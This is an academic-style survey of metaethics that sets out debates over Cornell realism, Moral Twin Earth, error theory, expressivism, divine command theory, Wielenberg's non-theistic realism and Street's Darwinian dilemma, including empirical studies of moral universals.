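Sturgeon, Brink and Richard Boyd all worked or studied at Cornell University, so philosophers call their view Cornell realism. On this view, moral properties are natural properties that we may be unable to define in non-moral terms. In *How to Be a Moral Realist*, Boyd (1988) explains how this is possible by comparing goodness with health.

Healthy people tend to have several properties at once, such as energy, sound organs and resistance to disease. These occur together because each helps to maintain the others, or because some process in the body maintains them all. Boyd calls such a group a homeostatic cluster, after the way a body keeps its temperature steady. No exact list of conditions defines health. Some people are neither clearly healthy nor clearly unhealthy, and a definition that classified them all would be artificial and of no use to medicine.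 Similarly, members of a biological species share most but not all of a set of features, and if one species evolves from another there must be intermediate cases.

Boyd's account of goodness has three parts:

1. Human beings have various needs, which we can discover by observation. They include medical needs and probably love, friendship, cooperation, art, recreation and some control over one's own life.
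2. In moderation, satisfying one of these needs helps to satisfy the others. Mutual respect, democracy, education and good manners help to keep them together.
3. Moral goodness consists in this cluster and in whatever sustains it. Actions, policies and character traits are good to the extent that they promote it.

These goods can still conflict. Boyd compares dealing with such conflicts to designing a car. An engineer has to balance economy, performance and comfort, but better technology allows more of all three.

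On this account, people learn what is good by observing human beings, including themselves. Some of the evidence becomes available only when societies change. Boyd thinks nobody could have understood how democracy helps hold human goods together until there were some limited democracies, and that experience of these helped people see what was wrong with slavery. He believes most people have been mistaken in basing morality on God. This need not have stopped them from learning moral facts, just as biologists before Darwin learned a great deal of anatomy while crediting God with designing animals.

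Boyd claims only that his account is plausible, and he admits that it is optimistic. Slave owners might enjoy friendship, art, leisure and self-government, which support one another and depend on the work of slaves. Boyd can answer that goodness includes the slaves' needs and that equality makes the cluster more stable. But equality may not make it more stable, and slavery would still be wrong if it did not. If he answers only that everyone's needs count, his case against slavery rests on a moral principle, and the comparison with health does not explain why we should accept it.

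### Moral Twin Earth

Boyd also has to explain how "good" could refer to a cluster that nobody had in mind when they learned the word. He answers that a word refers to whatever regulates its use so that what people say with the word tends, over time, to become true of that thing. That is how "water" referred to H2O before anyone knew chemistry. On a planet with XYZ in its lakes instead, "water" would refer to XYZ.

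Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons objected in 1991 with a story about another planet, Moral Twin Earth. Its inhabitants use "right" and "wrong" to praise, blame and decide what to do, as we do, but a different property regulates their use of these words. Suppose that producing the most welfare regulates our use of "right", and respecting individual rights regulates theirs. We would say it is right to kill the patient in Room 306 for his organs, and they would say it is wrong. According to Boyd's theory, we would be talking about different things and so would not disagree, just as we don't disagree with people who call XYZ "water". Horgan and Timmons think we obviously would disagree. If so, "right" does not refer to whatever regulates its use.

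R. M. Hare made a similar point in 1952, according to an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism*. In his example, a missionary calls meek and gentle people "good", while a cannibal uses the word for bold people who collect many scalps. They understand each other, but apply the word to different people because they disagree about whom to admire.

Boyd has since argued that we cannot discover what determines a word's reference by reflecting on the word, because its reference may depend on what people achieve by using it, which they may not understand themselves. He had observed in 1988 that we translate a foreign word as "good" only if its speakers use it in discussing human well-being and harm. If human needs partly regulate how the word is used on both planets, it may refer to the same thing on both, and people on one planet may simply have made more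 mistakes about it.

Other critics doubt that the story is evidence of anything. Janice Dowell argues that competence in English gives people no authority about what words mean in a language that nobody speaks. David Plunkett and Tim Sundell point out that people can disagree even when they use a word with different meanings. Two people arguing over whether a racehorse is an athlete may agree on all the facts about the horse but disagree about how to use "athlete". People on the two planets could likewise disagree about whether to kill the patient, even if they mean different things by "right".

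This last reply preserves Boyd's theory of reference but has a drawback. If the planets are divided by a decision about what to do, their dispute isn't about any natural fact, and both sides could know all the facts about clusters and still disagree. A realist can still insist that each planet's moral claims are true independently of what anyone there believes. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) defends this position and quotes Boyd in support. But most people who believe in objective morality would expect the question of whether killing the patient is wrong to have the same answer on both planets.

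### Jackson's argument from supervenience

Frank Jackson, who invented the story of Mary, defends a different kind of naturalism in *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998). He argues that moral properties are descriptive, meaning that we could in principle pick them out without using moral words. With small changes of wording, his argument runs:

1. Nothing could differ morally without differing in its natural features.
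2. So for each possible wrong act, any act with exactly the same natural features, including its circumstances, would also be wrong.
3. Let N be the property of having the features of the first of these acts, or those of the second, and so on through all of them. Necessarily, an act is wrong if and only if it has N.
4. If it is necessary that whatever has one property has the other, they are the same property.
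5. So wrongness is N, which is a natural property.

The fourth step is controversial. Having three angles and having three sides seem to be different properties, even though every triangle necessarily has both. The step also looks too strong for a naturalist's purposes. Suppose that God necessarily exists and necessarily forbids exactly the acts that have N. Then being forbidden by God would be the same property as N, and would count as natural. Critics also doubt that a property can consist of an endless list of alternatives with nothing in common. Kit Fine and Gideon Rosen reject the first step. They think moral principles hold with a weaker kind of necessity, so an act with the same natural features could, in the strictest sense, have differed morally.

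N is too long for anyone to state, so Jackson needs to explain how people can talk about it. He treats moral words as functionalists treat "pain". People share many opinions about morality, for instance that torture is normally wrong, that fair treatment is right and that someone who thinks an act wrong is usually less inclined to do it. Together these opinions describe a network of roles, and rightness is the property that has the role we associate with "right". Since our present opinions contain mistakes, Jackson uses the ones we would hold after as much debate and reflection as possible, which he calls mature folk morality. He can also answer Moore, because the correct analysis of "right" is so complicated that any short version will leave an open question.

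Jackson's account works best if everyone would end up with the same mature morality. If one society's mature morality gave priority to welfare and another's to rights, "right" would stand for a different property in each, and Horgan and Timmons could repeat their objection. Jackson expects people to converge, but nobody has shown that they would.

Even if Jackson's argument fails, naturalists can explain supervenience more easily than other realists can. If wrongness is a natural property, two acts with the same natural properties cannot differ in wrongness. Anyone who thinks that moral facts are something beyond natural facts has to explain why they never vary unless the natural facts do.

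### Mackie's argument from queerness

A strict naturalist can also deny that there are any moral facts. J. L. Mackie argued in 1977 that objective values would be "queer", unlike anything else in the universe. If cruelty were objectively wrong, this fact would give everyone a reason not to be cruel, whatever they wanted. Ordinary facts do not seem to work like this. The fact that a glass contains poison gives you a reason not to drink it only because you want to live. An essay in Boston Review makes a similar contrast with a dropped stone, which has no obligation to fall.

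Mackie also thought people would need some mysterious faculty to detect objective values, since they cannot see or measure them. He found the connection between cruelty and wrongness mysterious too. When we say that burning the cat is wrong *because* it is cruel, we imply a connection that is neither a law of logic nor a law of nature.

He thought that ordinary moral judgements nevertheless include the claim that there are such values, and concluded that these judgements are all false. This view is called the error theory. An error theorist must say that "torture is wrong" is false, but need not say that torture is permissible, because that is also a moral claim and false for the same reason. Error theorists can hate torture and campaign against it, but they cannot consistently say that torturers do anything wrong.

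That is very hard to accept. Harman says the same of any view on which death camps were not immoral, but adds that people once found it hard to believe that the earth is round. The evidence about the earth was strong, though, whereas Mackie relies on a philosophical claim that people cannot have reasons that apply regardless of what they want. Many people will be more confident that torture is wrong than that this claim is true. The claim also threatens reasons for belief, since we normally think that people ought to believe what the evidence supports even if they would prefer not to. If such reasons are too queer to exist, nobody who dislikes Mackie's conclusion has a reason to accept it.

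Some naturalists reply that moral facts need not have the queer feature. Peter Railton defines what is good for people as what they would want for themselves if they had full information. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and doesn't know that dehydration is the cause. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to drink clear fluids, so drinking them is good for him. For Railton, acting rightly means following a standard that counts everyone's interests equally. He accepts that someone who does not care about this standard may have no reason to follow it. Richard Joyce objects that when we call an act "wrong", we mean that everyone has a reason not to do it. The dispute resembles the one about Kammerer's witches, because the real thing Railton calls "wrong" may lack the feature that made people want the word.

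### Expressing an attitude

Expressivists agree with Mackie that there are no objective values but deny that people claim there are any when they make moral judgements. They think someone who says "torture is wrong" is expressing disapproval of torture or telling people not to do it. *Moral Realism* (2014) contrasts this position with the error theory, which implies that ordinary moral practice rests on a mistake. Harman compares moral judgements, as expressivists understand them, to "Alas!" and "Close the door!", which nobody expects to explain an observation.

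Expressivism easily handles several of the earlier problems. Moore's question stays open because describing an act is different from condemning it. The missionary and the cannibal disagree because their attitudes conflict. Supervenience holds because it would make no sense to condemn one act and approve of another exactly like it.

But people also say "That's true!" when someone condemns torture, and nobody says that about "Alas!" Simon Blackburn answers that calling "torture is wrong" true is just condemning torture again. He can even say that torture would be wrong if everyone approved of it, since this expresses disapproval of torture in that situation too. These moves bring his view so close to moral realism that it is hard to say what he still denies. He still explains moral talk differently from realists, starting from people's attitudes and never mentioning moral facts, as Price recommends.

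Peter Geach raised a harder problem for expressivism. Someone who says "If torture is wrong, then paying a torturer is wrong" may not disapprove of either. If we add "Torture is wrong", it follows that paying a torturer is wrong. This argument is valid only if "torture is wrong" means the same thing in both places, so its meaning cannot simply be the speaker's disapproval. Loar raised the same difficulty for the view that Mary gains only an ability. Expressivists have proposed special logics of attitudes to explain why such arguments are valid, but these take some effort to construct, whereas realists can use ordinary logic.

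### Whether people think morality is objective

Mackie and the expressivists disagree about what ordinary speakers mean, which psychologists can investigate. In 2008 Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley gave participants statements about scientific facts, morality, social conventions and taste, and asked whether each was true, false or a matter of opinion. They also told participants that someone else disagreed with them, and asked whether that person must be mistaken or whether possibly neither was. Participants treated moral statements as almost as objective as factual ones, and as much more objective than conventions or tastes. But they were far more objectivist about robbery than about abortion, and those who based their morality on God were more objectivist than others.

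Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues found in 2011 that the answers also depend on who disagrees. When both people came from the participants' own culture, participants usually said that at least one side must be wrong. They were less willing to say so when one person came from a remote tribe, and even less willing when one was an extraterrestrial with a very different way of life. This is awkward for Horgan and Timmons, since their argument relies on our sense that we would have a real disagreement with people on another planet.

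Thomas Pölzler and Jennifer Cole Wright argue that the earlier questions were poor measures of objectivism. A participant who says that neither side need be mistaken may be imagining that the circumstances differ, or may be unsure which side is right. In their own studies, they explained several theories to participants, including realism, relativism and the view that moral judgements express attitudes, and checked that participants understood them. Most answers were anti-realist, and many participants gave different answers for different issues.

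If ordinary people are not consistent realists, Mackie was wrong to attribute one error to all moral judgements, and expressivists who offer a single account of what everyone means are wrong too. The findings weaken the common argument that we should accept moral realism because it fits how everyone already thinks. They do not show whether torture is objectively wrong, since most people could be mistaken about that.

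## A command to be cruel: whether moral obligation depends on God

Mackie was an atheist who thought objective values would be too queer to exist. Yet in *The Miracle of Theism* (1982) he conceded that if they did exist, they would make a god's existence more probable. Secular Frontier's *J.L. Mackie’s Argument from Queerness against Objective Values* quotes his reason. Moral properties form "so odd a cluster of properties and relations" that they would be most unlikely to arise in the ordinary course of events unless an all-powerful god created them. Mackie could avoid the conclusion by denying objective values, but most philosophers accept or lean toward moral realism, so they need another answer to his argument.

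William Lane Craig, the theist who rejects abstract objects, argues deductively:

1. If God does not exist, there are no objective moral values or duties.
2. There are objective moral values and duties.
3. So God exists.

To explain "objective", Craig says that the Holocaust would still have been wrong if the Nazis had won the war and killed or brainwashed everyone who disagreed with them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Arguments for the Existence of God* also gives a weaker version, on which God probably exists because God is the best explanation of moral obligations. Craig's version fails if there is any way for values to exist without God. The weaker version only has to show that God explains moral obligations better than anything else does, and Mackie's concession supports this version. Atheists have accepted each of Craig's premises, but usually not both. Friedrich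 Nietzsche thought that traditional morality could not survive without God, while atheists who are moral realists accept the second premise and reject the first.

### Adams's theory of obligation

In *Finite and Infinite Goods* (1999), the American philosopher Robert Adams worked out in detail how morality could depend on God. He treats goodness and obligation separately. In his view, God is the standard of goodness, and other things are good if they resemble God in the right way. If the emperor Marcus Aurelius was merciful, for example, his character was good in that respect because God is merciful.

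Someone who breaks an obligation deserves blame, whereas someone who makes a mistake in logic may feel silly but has no reason to feel guilty. Adams explains this difference by saying that obligations are social requirements. Part of being a parent or a citizen is having to meet certain demands. But many social demands have no moral force, and some societies are evil. Moral obligations must therefore come from a relationship that people have good reason to value and that lets them criticise their own society. Adams thinks the relationship between human beings and a loving God who created them fits best, and concludes that moral obligations are the commands of that God.

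Adams's claim is about what wrongness is, not what the word "wrong" means. An atheist who says that stealing is wrong does not mean that God forbids it, just as people who asked for water before modern chemistry did not mean H2O. According to Adams, we can learn what wrongness must be like from how we use the word. It must be objective, people must have reason to avoid it, and those who do wrong must deserve blame. He then argues that being contrary to a loving God's commands fits this description best. Boyd and Jackson use a similar method to identify moral properties with natural ones, so Moore's open question argument is no more of a problem for Adams than for them.

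### If God commanded cruelty

The oldest objection comes from Plato's *Euthyphro*. If God commands kindness because it is right, its rightness does not depend on the command. If kindness is right only because God commands it, God seems to have had no moral reason to command it rather than cruelty.

Morriston (2009), in *What if God commanded something terrible?*, imagines that God orders people to sacrifice randomly chosen ten-year-olds every year, in a ritual that causes them prolonged and excruciating pain. He argues:

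1. If divine command theory is true, whatever God commands is obligatory.
2. God could command the sacrifice.
3. So if the theory is true, the sacrifice could be obligatory.
4. But the sacrifice could not be obligatory.
5. So the theory is false.

The usual reply is that a perfectly good God could not command such a thing. Adams's theory allows this reply because it makes only obligation depend on commands. God can command kindness because kindness is good, and the command then makes it obligatory. Morriston wonders whether such a God would be all-powerful, since we can apparently conceive of a being who can do everything God can and can also choose to command the sacrifice. He admits that this is not a serious problem, because a theist can say that God has as much power as perfect goodness allows.

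A critic may insist that the sacrifice would still be obligatory *if* God commanded it, even though God never could. Some theists answer that any conditional with an impossible "if" clause is automatically true, a rule Clarke-Doane also relied on in the case of 17 being prime. By this rule, "If God commanded the sacrifice, it would be wrong" is also true, so neither conditional counts against the theory. But Morriston (2001), in *Must There Be a Standard of Moral Goodness Apart from God?*, points out that if God exists necessarily, the same rule makes it true that "If God did not exist, people could still be good or bad." Theists who think all goodness depends on God need that conditional to be false.

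Adams did not want his theory to depend on God being unable to command evil. On his view, only a loving God's commands create obligations. A God who ordered the sacrifice would not be loving, so it would not be wrong to disobey. But it would not be wrong to obey either, because nothing would be wrong in a world without a loving God. Adams accepts this, but he suggests that we can judge cruelty in such a world from the standpoint of our own, where a loving God disapproves of it.

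He also says that if he found out there was no God, he would give up his theory and still believe that cruelty is wrong. Morriston compares him to someone who thinks that water is XYZ and then learns that there is no XYZ. That person should conclude that the theory was mistaken, not that there is no water.

This shows that Adams would never have to approve of cruelty, but it does not remove the original difficulty. Causing intense suffering seems to count heavily against an act in every possible world, but on Adams's theory it does so only in worlds with a loving God. A theist can avoid the problem by insisting that a loving God exists in every possible world, but the theory then depends on a claim that Adams hoped to do without.

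James Rissler thinks God might have good reasons, beyond human understanding, for commanding someone to torture children. He thinks a person who is certain of having received such a command should obey it, and that everyone else should try to stop that person. Morriston imagines a man called Abe who tells his pastor and congregation that God wants him to torture children. They agree that God is good and sometimes has mysterious reasons, but they conclude that Abe has lost his mind. Abe has no more evidence than they do. He differs from them only in being unable to stop believing that God gave the command, and that does not make him rational.

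Adams prefers Immanuel Kant's view that Abraham, when a voice told him to sacrifice his son, should have been surer that killing his son was wrong than that the voice was God's. Believers who reason this way use their moral beliefs to decide what God has commanded. That is consistent with Adams's theory, since people can recognise wrongness without knowing what it is, just as they could recognise water before they knew what it was.

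### What makes God good

If being good just means doing whatever God commands, then calling God good does not rule out a command to be cruel. Craig and Adams avoid this problem by making God, or God's nature, the standard of goodness. Morriston then asks, in a new version of Plato's question, whether God is good because God is loving and just, or whether love and justice are good because God has them. If God is good because of love and justice, then they are the real standard and would be good even if there were no God.

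William Alston suggested a way a theist might say that love is good because God is loving. He compared God to the metal bar in Paris that used to be the standard for the metre. A table was a metre long if it matched the bar, and the bar did not have to match anything else. Morriston answers with Kripke's view that people used the bar only to pick out a certain length. A table of that length would still have been a metre long if the bar had shrunk or disappeared. Perhaps God likewise shows believers what goodness is without being what makes anything good.

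Alston acknowledged another weakness in the comparison. Any bar of the same length could have served as the standard, but he did not think God's role as the standard was similarly arbitrary. An obvious explanation is that only God is perfectly loving and just, but that again suggests that love and justice are what matter.

Alston's better argument is that explanations have to stop somewhere. If nobody can say why love is good, being unable to say why God is the standard is no worse. Morriston agrees that explanations must stop, but sees no reason to go beyond love and justice to a God who has them. Theists have a reason, because they believe that everything depends on God, but they can't use it in an argument meant to show that God exists.

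Some theists reply that God is identical to God's own nature, so God's love and justice are not separate from God. This doctrine, called divine simplicity, would remove the problem, but it is hard to see how a person could be a set of properties. Craig himself has denied that God could be both a person and a property.

### People who have heard no command

Many reasonable people do not believe in God, and they have obligations like everyone else. Morriston argues that Adams cannot account for these obligations, in a paper whose abstract is reproduced in Secular Frontier's *Wes Morriston’s The Moral Obligations of Reasonable Non-Believers*. IEET's *The Epistemological Objection to Divine Command Theory* explains why this is a problem for Adams in particular. He rejects the view that our obligations are whatever God wants us to do, because we could then have obligations that nobody had told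 us about. For the same reason, he cannot allow that God's commands bind people who never receive them.

Theists can answer that people may receive a command without knowing who gave it, just as drivers can obey a speed limit without knowing which authority set it. On this view, an atheist who feels that she must keep a promise is aware of God's command but does not recognise it as God's. The New Zealand philosopher Glenn Peoples also argues on his blog, Right Reason, that the objection is mistaken.

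But drivers know that *somebody* with authority set the limit. An atheist may reasonably think that her conscience comes from her upbringing and from evolution, and that nobody is giving her orders. Morriston, discussing Abe, says that you haven't given someone a command unless they can reasonably believe it came from you. If he is right, God has not commanded the atheist to keep her promises. Adams could drop the requirement that God's will be communicated, but an unexpressed wish is not much like a social requirement, and his theory relied on social requirements to explain why wrongdoers deserve blame.

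Wielenberg has raised a similar problem about psychopaths, who may be unable to recognise that any command has moral authority over them. Adam Lloyd Johnson replies to him in *God and Ethics*, a 2023 collection of papers.

### Moral truths with no foundation

Craig's first premise is false if some moral truths need no foundation. Wielenberg (2009), in *In Defense of Non-Natural, Non-Theistic Moral Realism*, holds that there are such truths, including that pain is bad in itself and that torturing innocent people for fun is wrong. On his view, these truths hold in every possible world and nothing else explains them. Together with ordinary facts, they explain other moral truths, such as why it is wrong to press a button just for fun when you know that it will torture an innocent person.

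David Enoch defends a similar view in *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011). As Jeffrey notes in *Varieties of Theism and Moral Explanation* (2021), Enoch rejects Harman's demand that moral facts help explain what we observe. Enoch grants that we should not believe in more kinds of things than we need, but he thinks we need normative truths (truths about what we have reason to do) to make decisions. Someone thinking about which career to choose assumes that some choices would be better than others, and is not just trying to predict what they will pick. Enoch's argument resembles Quine and Putnam's argument that we should believe in numbers because physics needs them. But his is less persuasive, because the success of physics is evidence that its theories are true, whereas we might have to assume that there are right answers even if there were none.

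This kind of realism is incompatible with strict naturalism. Wielenberg says that moral properties are neither natural nor supernatural, and that facts about them are abstract. He once called his view a form of naturalism but now calls it non-naturalism. A liberal naturalist can accept it because it does not involve a supernatural mind, and a theist can accept it too. The theist Richard Swinburne also holds that the most basic moral truths are necessary, and thinks that the existence of moral facts makes God only a little more probable. Other theists disagree with him, including Mawson (2002), who argues in *God's creation of morality* that God created morality and that necessary moral truths have no substance.

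Craig and J. P. Moreland object that they understand what it is for a person to be just, but not how justice could exist without people. Wielenberg replies that even if there were no people, it would still be a fact that giving people what they deserve is just. His reply makes the view intelligible, though it will not satisfy anyone who, like Craig, rejects abstract objects.

Craig also argues that without God human beings are just "accidental by-products of nature", like other animals, and that animals have no duties. Wielenberg answers that human beings could be accidental products of nature and still be able to reason, suffer, fall in love and tell right from wrong. He thinks any creature with such abilities has rights and duties. Critics object that infants and people with severe dementia have rights although they cannot reason. Wielenberg claims only that these abilities are sufficient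 for rights, not that they are necessary, but he still needs to explain why infants have rights.

### Whose basic truths are less puzzling

If theists may say that nothing explains why God exists, it is unclear why Wielenberg may not say that nothing explains why pain is bad. He argues that Adams and Craig rely on unexplained moral truths themselves. For Adams, goodness *is* God, so God cannot be the foundation of goodness, just as H2O is not the foundation of water. That goodness exists, and that it is loving and just, are therefore moral facts with no further explanation. Wielenberg compares the truths that each side takes as basic:

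| Adams, Craig and Moreland | Wielenberg |
|---|---|
| There is a being worthy of worship. | Pain is bad in itself. |
| You ought to do what the Good commands. | It is wrong to inflict pain just for fun. |
| The better a commander's character, the more reason there is to obey. | It is just to give people what they deserve. |

In the seventeenth century Ralph Cudworth pointed out that a command creates an obligation only if people are already obliged to obey the one who gives it. Adams has a partial answer. If moral obligations are identical to God's commands, asking why we are obliged to do what God commands is like asking why water is H2O, and Papineau argued that identities need no explanation. But the identity doesn't explain why there is a God whose commands could be obligations.

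William Wainwright suggests that necessary truths need an explanation unless they are trivial, like "All bachelors are unmarried". "Pain is bad" is not trivial, but neither is "God exists", which many theists also regard as necessary. Wainwright replies that God's existence has an explanation, which we would see if we fully understood God's nature. Wielenberg finds this obscure, and he adds that nothing would explain why God's nature has the remarkable feature that accounts for God's existence. He is right that both sides must accept some nontrivial necessary truth without an explanation.

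Adams can still explain some things that Wielenberg cannot. If God is merciful in every possible world, and goodness consists in resembling God, then mercy is good in every possible world. Wielenberg may have to treat the goodness of mercy as one more basic truth. But Adams's God has several features that nothing explains, including love, mercy and justice, so his theory is not obviously simpler.

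Wielenberg's answer to Mackie is also incomplete. Mackie asked what it means to say that an act is wrong *because* it is cruel. Wielenberg answered in 2009 that acts of that kind are wrong in every possible world. But 17 is also prime in every possible world where someone is cruel, and nobody thinks it is prime because of the cruelty. Moral Apologetics' *God and Cosmos, Chapter 4, Part II (Moral Value)* reports that Wielenberg later distinguished three kinds of supervenience in his book *Robust Ethics*. There he says that an act's natural features *make* it wrong, in something like the way causes produce their effects. This is closer to what we mean by "because", though the making is a basic relation that science does not describe.

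In *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, a reviewer attracted to both moral realism and theism finds the argument in Wielenberg's *Robust Ethics* that theism has no advantage less satisfying than the rest of the book. McNabb (2018) objects in *Wile E. Coyote and the Craggy Rocks Below* that Wielenberg's theory does not capture what moral experience is like. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* suggests that moral truths may seem less odd in a universe that depends on a person.

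The idea that morality depends on God is plausible for obligations, since a demand is easier to understand if somebody makes it. It is much less plausible for the badness of pain, which does not seem to need anyone's authority. If suffering is bad in itself, everyone already has a reason not to burn cats. A command from God might explain why people who burn them are also disobeying him, but it doesn't seem necessary to explain why they shouldn't.

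### When doing right costs too much

Another moral argument starts from the authority of morality, not from its foundation. Layman (2002), in *God and the Moral Order*, defends three premises:

1. In every actual case, people have most reason to do what morality requires.
2. If there is no God and no life after death, morality sometimes requires a great sacrifice that does only modest good.
3. Nobody has most reason to make a great sacrifice that does only modest good.

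Layman uses "sacrifice" to mean a permanent loss for which nothing ever compensates the person. If all three premises are true, either God exists or there is life after death.

Layman's main example is Ms. Poore, who has worked hard for years but is still very poor. She could steal a large sum from someone so rich that the loss would do little harm, and she is very unlikely to be caught. The money would pay for decent housing, an education and treatment for a painful illness. He thinks it would be wrong to steal it. But if this life is all she has, honesty will probably deprive her of most of what would make it go well.

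Some philosophers say virtue is its own reward. Layman replies with the example of Ms. Goodwin, an entirely honest woman who is in prison for life on false charges. Her family has turned against her, and she lives on bread and water. The warden will free her if she helps him steal some money. Her virtue may be valuable to her, but it is hard to believe it makes up for her suffering.

Layman's argument for God requires him to rule out a life after death without God. He considers karma, the doctrine that people's conduct in one life determines their circumstances in the next. Without God, impersonal laws would have to keep track of everyone's choices and intentions and give each person exactly what they deserve. He argues that such a complicated system, operating in the service of justice, would itself be evidence of a designer.

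Mackie discussed an older argument of this kind, which peped's *Extract 1* reproduces. The argument assumes that people always have most reason to do what will make them happiest in the long run. Layman's third premise is more modest. He agrees that you should accept a small loss to save ten children from a painful death.

Naturalists can reject the first premise and say that Ms. Poore has most reason to steal, although stealing is wrong. Layman answers that giving morality our full allegiance would then be irrational, because we would sometimes be acting on the weaker reasons. Naturalists can instead reject the third premise and say that she has most reason to be honest, even though it will ruin her life. This reply seems better, because the first and third premises are hard to believe together. If Ms. Poore has most reason to be honest only if there is a God or an afterlife, anyone unsure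 about both should be just as unsure that she does. Layman says that people find themselves assuming that moral reasons are the strongest. But those who assume this without thinking about an afterlife seem to believe that duty outweighs even a great sacrifice. Layman claims only that his argument adds something to a larger case for God.

### Which God

Jeffrey argues that the word "theism" is not specific enough to show what difference God would make to morality. Her main example is an argument by Mark Murphy, who compares God to a cat that someone shuts in a room with some water to drink. When the owner returns days later to a living cat and an empty bowl, the cat explains where the water went. Murphy argues that a perfect being would likewise be the source of everything and have immediate control over it, so if such a being exists, it must explain the moral laws.

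Jeffrey replies that theists need not think of God's perfection in this way. A loving God who respected human freedom might leave people to make their own moral rules. Or God might have created human nature and let it determine what is good for people, with no need for commands. Some theists hold that God consists of everything in the universe, in which case God would depend on those things and could not explain them.

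That last view is not theism, if theism means belief in a personal God on whom everything else depends, but the other two are compatible with theism. So even someone convinced that morality depends on God would need a further reason to accept Adams's theory, which requires a God who gives commands. Layman's argument requires a God who will compensate Ms. Poore for what she loses by being honest, and he assumes that a perfectly loving God would do so.

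## Evolved moral beliefs: whether they could match moral facts

Adams and Wielenberg disagree about what makes cruelty wrong, but both assume that people can usually tell that it is. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that moral realists cannot explain this ability. With small changes of wording, her argument runs:

1. Natural selection has greatly influenced what people value.
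2. If its influence had nothing to do with moral truth, most of our moral beliefs could be true only by extraordinary luck.
3. If selection favoured these beliefs because they were true, that is a scientific claim, and there is a better explanation of why it favoured them.
4. So realists must either accept that most of our moral beliefs are probably false or rely on bad science.

Street argues against realism about every kind of value. She thinks that things have value because creatures value them, so evolved creatures would unsurprisingly be right about much of what has value. She doesn't conclude that nothing is wrong, or draw any conclusion about God. Her dilemma resembles Field's challenge about numbers, but it adds an account of where our beliefs about value came from.

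### Evidence that selection shaped our values

People almost everywhere think that they have reason to protect their own lives, that they owe more to their children than to strangers, and that they should return favours. Creatures with the opposite values would have walked off cliffs and attacked their young, and so left few descendants. Chimpanzees also seem inclined to help those who have groomed them or shared food with them.

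In Street's view, our ancestors inherited simple inclinations, which influenced people's beliefs once they could speak and reflect. She does not think that anyone inherits the belief that favours deserve a return. If we had evolved to be more like lions, men might feel that they ought to kill other men's children, and the mothers might not resent them for it. She admits that the details are speculative and presents her argument as conditional on the general picture being right.

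Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) tested part of that account in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*. They predicted that people in every society would approve of seven kinds of cooperative behaviour. They collected 3,460 paragraphs about morality from archived ethnographies of 60 societies, chosen to represent the world's regions. Two of the researchers coded all the paragraphs, and a third person who did not know the hypothesis coded the 1,426 that seemed relevant. The table shows how many societies had at least one paragraph in which people approved of each behaviour.

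| Behaviour | Share of the 60 societies |
|---|---|
| Respecting others' property | 90% |
| Helping family | 78% |
| Helping one's group | 73% |
| Returning favours and injuries | 72% |
| Respecting superiors | 58% |
| Being brave | 53% |
| Dividing disputed resources | 15% |

People approved of the behavior in 961 of the 962 observations. The exception was among the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired open theft as a sign of dominance, although seven other paragraphs showed that they approved of respecting property. The low figure for dividing resources does not necessarily mean that the other societies disapproved of it, since the ethnographers may not have recorded their views.

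The coders counted even a mention of "property rights" or "family loyalty" as approval, which makes the near-unanimity less impressive. At first they also often disagreed about which paragraphs concerned the division of resources, and they settled their differences by discussion. But they never disagreed about whether a paragraph expressed approval or disapproval. In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) later used software to search texts about 256 societies and again found most of the seven values in most of the societies.

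Critics mainly object that morality includes more than cooperation. Paul Bloom points out, in a comment published with the 2019 study, that people everywhere also have moral views about sex and the treatment of the dead. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* criticizes the theory for neglecting disgust. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban cite the Indian prohibition on killing cows, which they say has made people go hungry. Curry and colleagues reply that Indians may think of cows as family, but if a cow can count as family, it is hard to see what could refute the theory.

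These objections matter little to Street's argument, which requires only that evolution greatly influenced our values, not that it explains all of them. A more relevant limitation is that the study cannot separate inherited inclinations from customs that many societies adopted because they worked. Street could accept that too, because she says that anything else that extensively shaped our values would create the same dilemma if scientists could explain its influence without mentioning moral truth.

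### Luck or tracking

The first possibility is that natural selection had nothing to do with moral truth. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which would get you there only by chance. The obvious reply is that people can correct their values by reflecting on them and giving some up. Street answers that we can assess some values only by relying on others. If nearly all the values we started with were mistaken, making them consistent would not bring us any closer to the truth.

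The realist can say instead that natural selection favoured people who recognised moral truths. Street asks how recognising them would have helped. An animal that fails to notice a fire may burn to death, but failing to notice a moral truth poses no such physical danger. She argues instead that values link a situation to a useful response, much as a reflex pulls your hand from a hot surface. Parents who thought they should care for their children did care for them, so more of the children survived. This explanation works whether or not the parents were right.

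Street's explanation also accounts for values that many of us now reject. For example, people tend to believe that outsiders deserve worse treatment than members of their own group. This tendency would have directed help towards relatives and people likely to return it, but realists can hardly say that the belief spread because it is true.

Moral insight might be a by-product of general intelligence, as our ability to do astrophysics seems to be. Street replies that an ability as specialised as moral insight would be most unlikely to appear by accident. The comparison is also weak because astrophysicists can correct their theories by observing the stars. If Harman is right that moral facts explain none of our observations, moral thinkers have no similar way to correct theirs.

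Naturalist realists have a better chance of defending the claim that selection tracked moral truth. A state can usefully link a situation to a response and also track something. A frog's visual signal does both, since the response it triggers helped the frog's ancestors only because there was food in front of them. If moral facts are facts about what helps people cooperate, people who could recognise those facts may have done better because of it. Curry and colleagues suggest that moral judgements seem to concern an objective reality because cooperation is itself objectively real. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, also argues that the three main objections to tracking fail.

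Street replies that naturalists must still say why goodness is cooperation rather than something else. They decide this by consulting their moral judgements, which selection has influenced, and it is hard to see how knowing the right answer could have helped anyone survive. Her reply is persuasive because cooperation includes favouring one's own group, and naturalists who reject such favouritism need a further standard. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, adds that knowing many moral facts of this kind would not settle what to do.

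### Whether pain is an exception

The badness of pain may seem to be something nobody could be wrong about. Street asks realists whether a sensation can be pain if the person who has it doesn't mind it. Some patients report that after taking certain drugs they feel the same sensation but it no longer bothers them. Suppose another drug made a patient enjoy the sensation. If it is still pain, it seems odd to insist that the patient has a reason to stop it. If it is no longer pain, then pain is bad partly because people dislike it, so its badness depends on an attitude.

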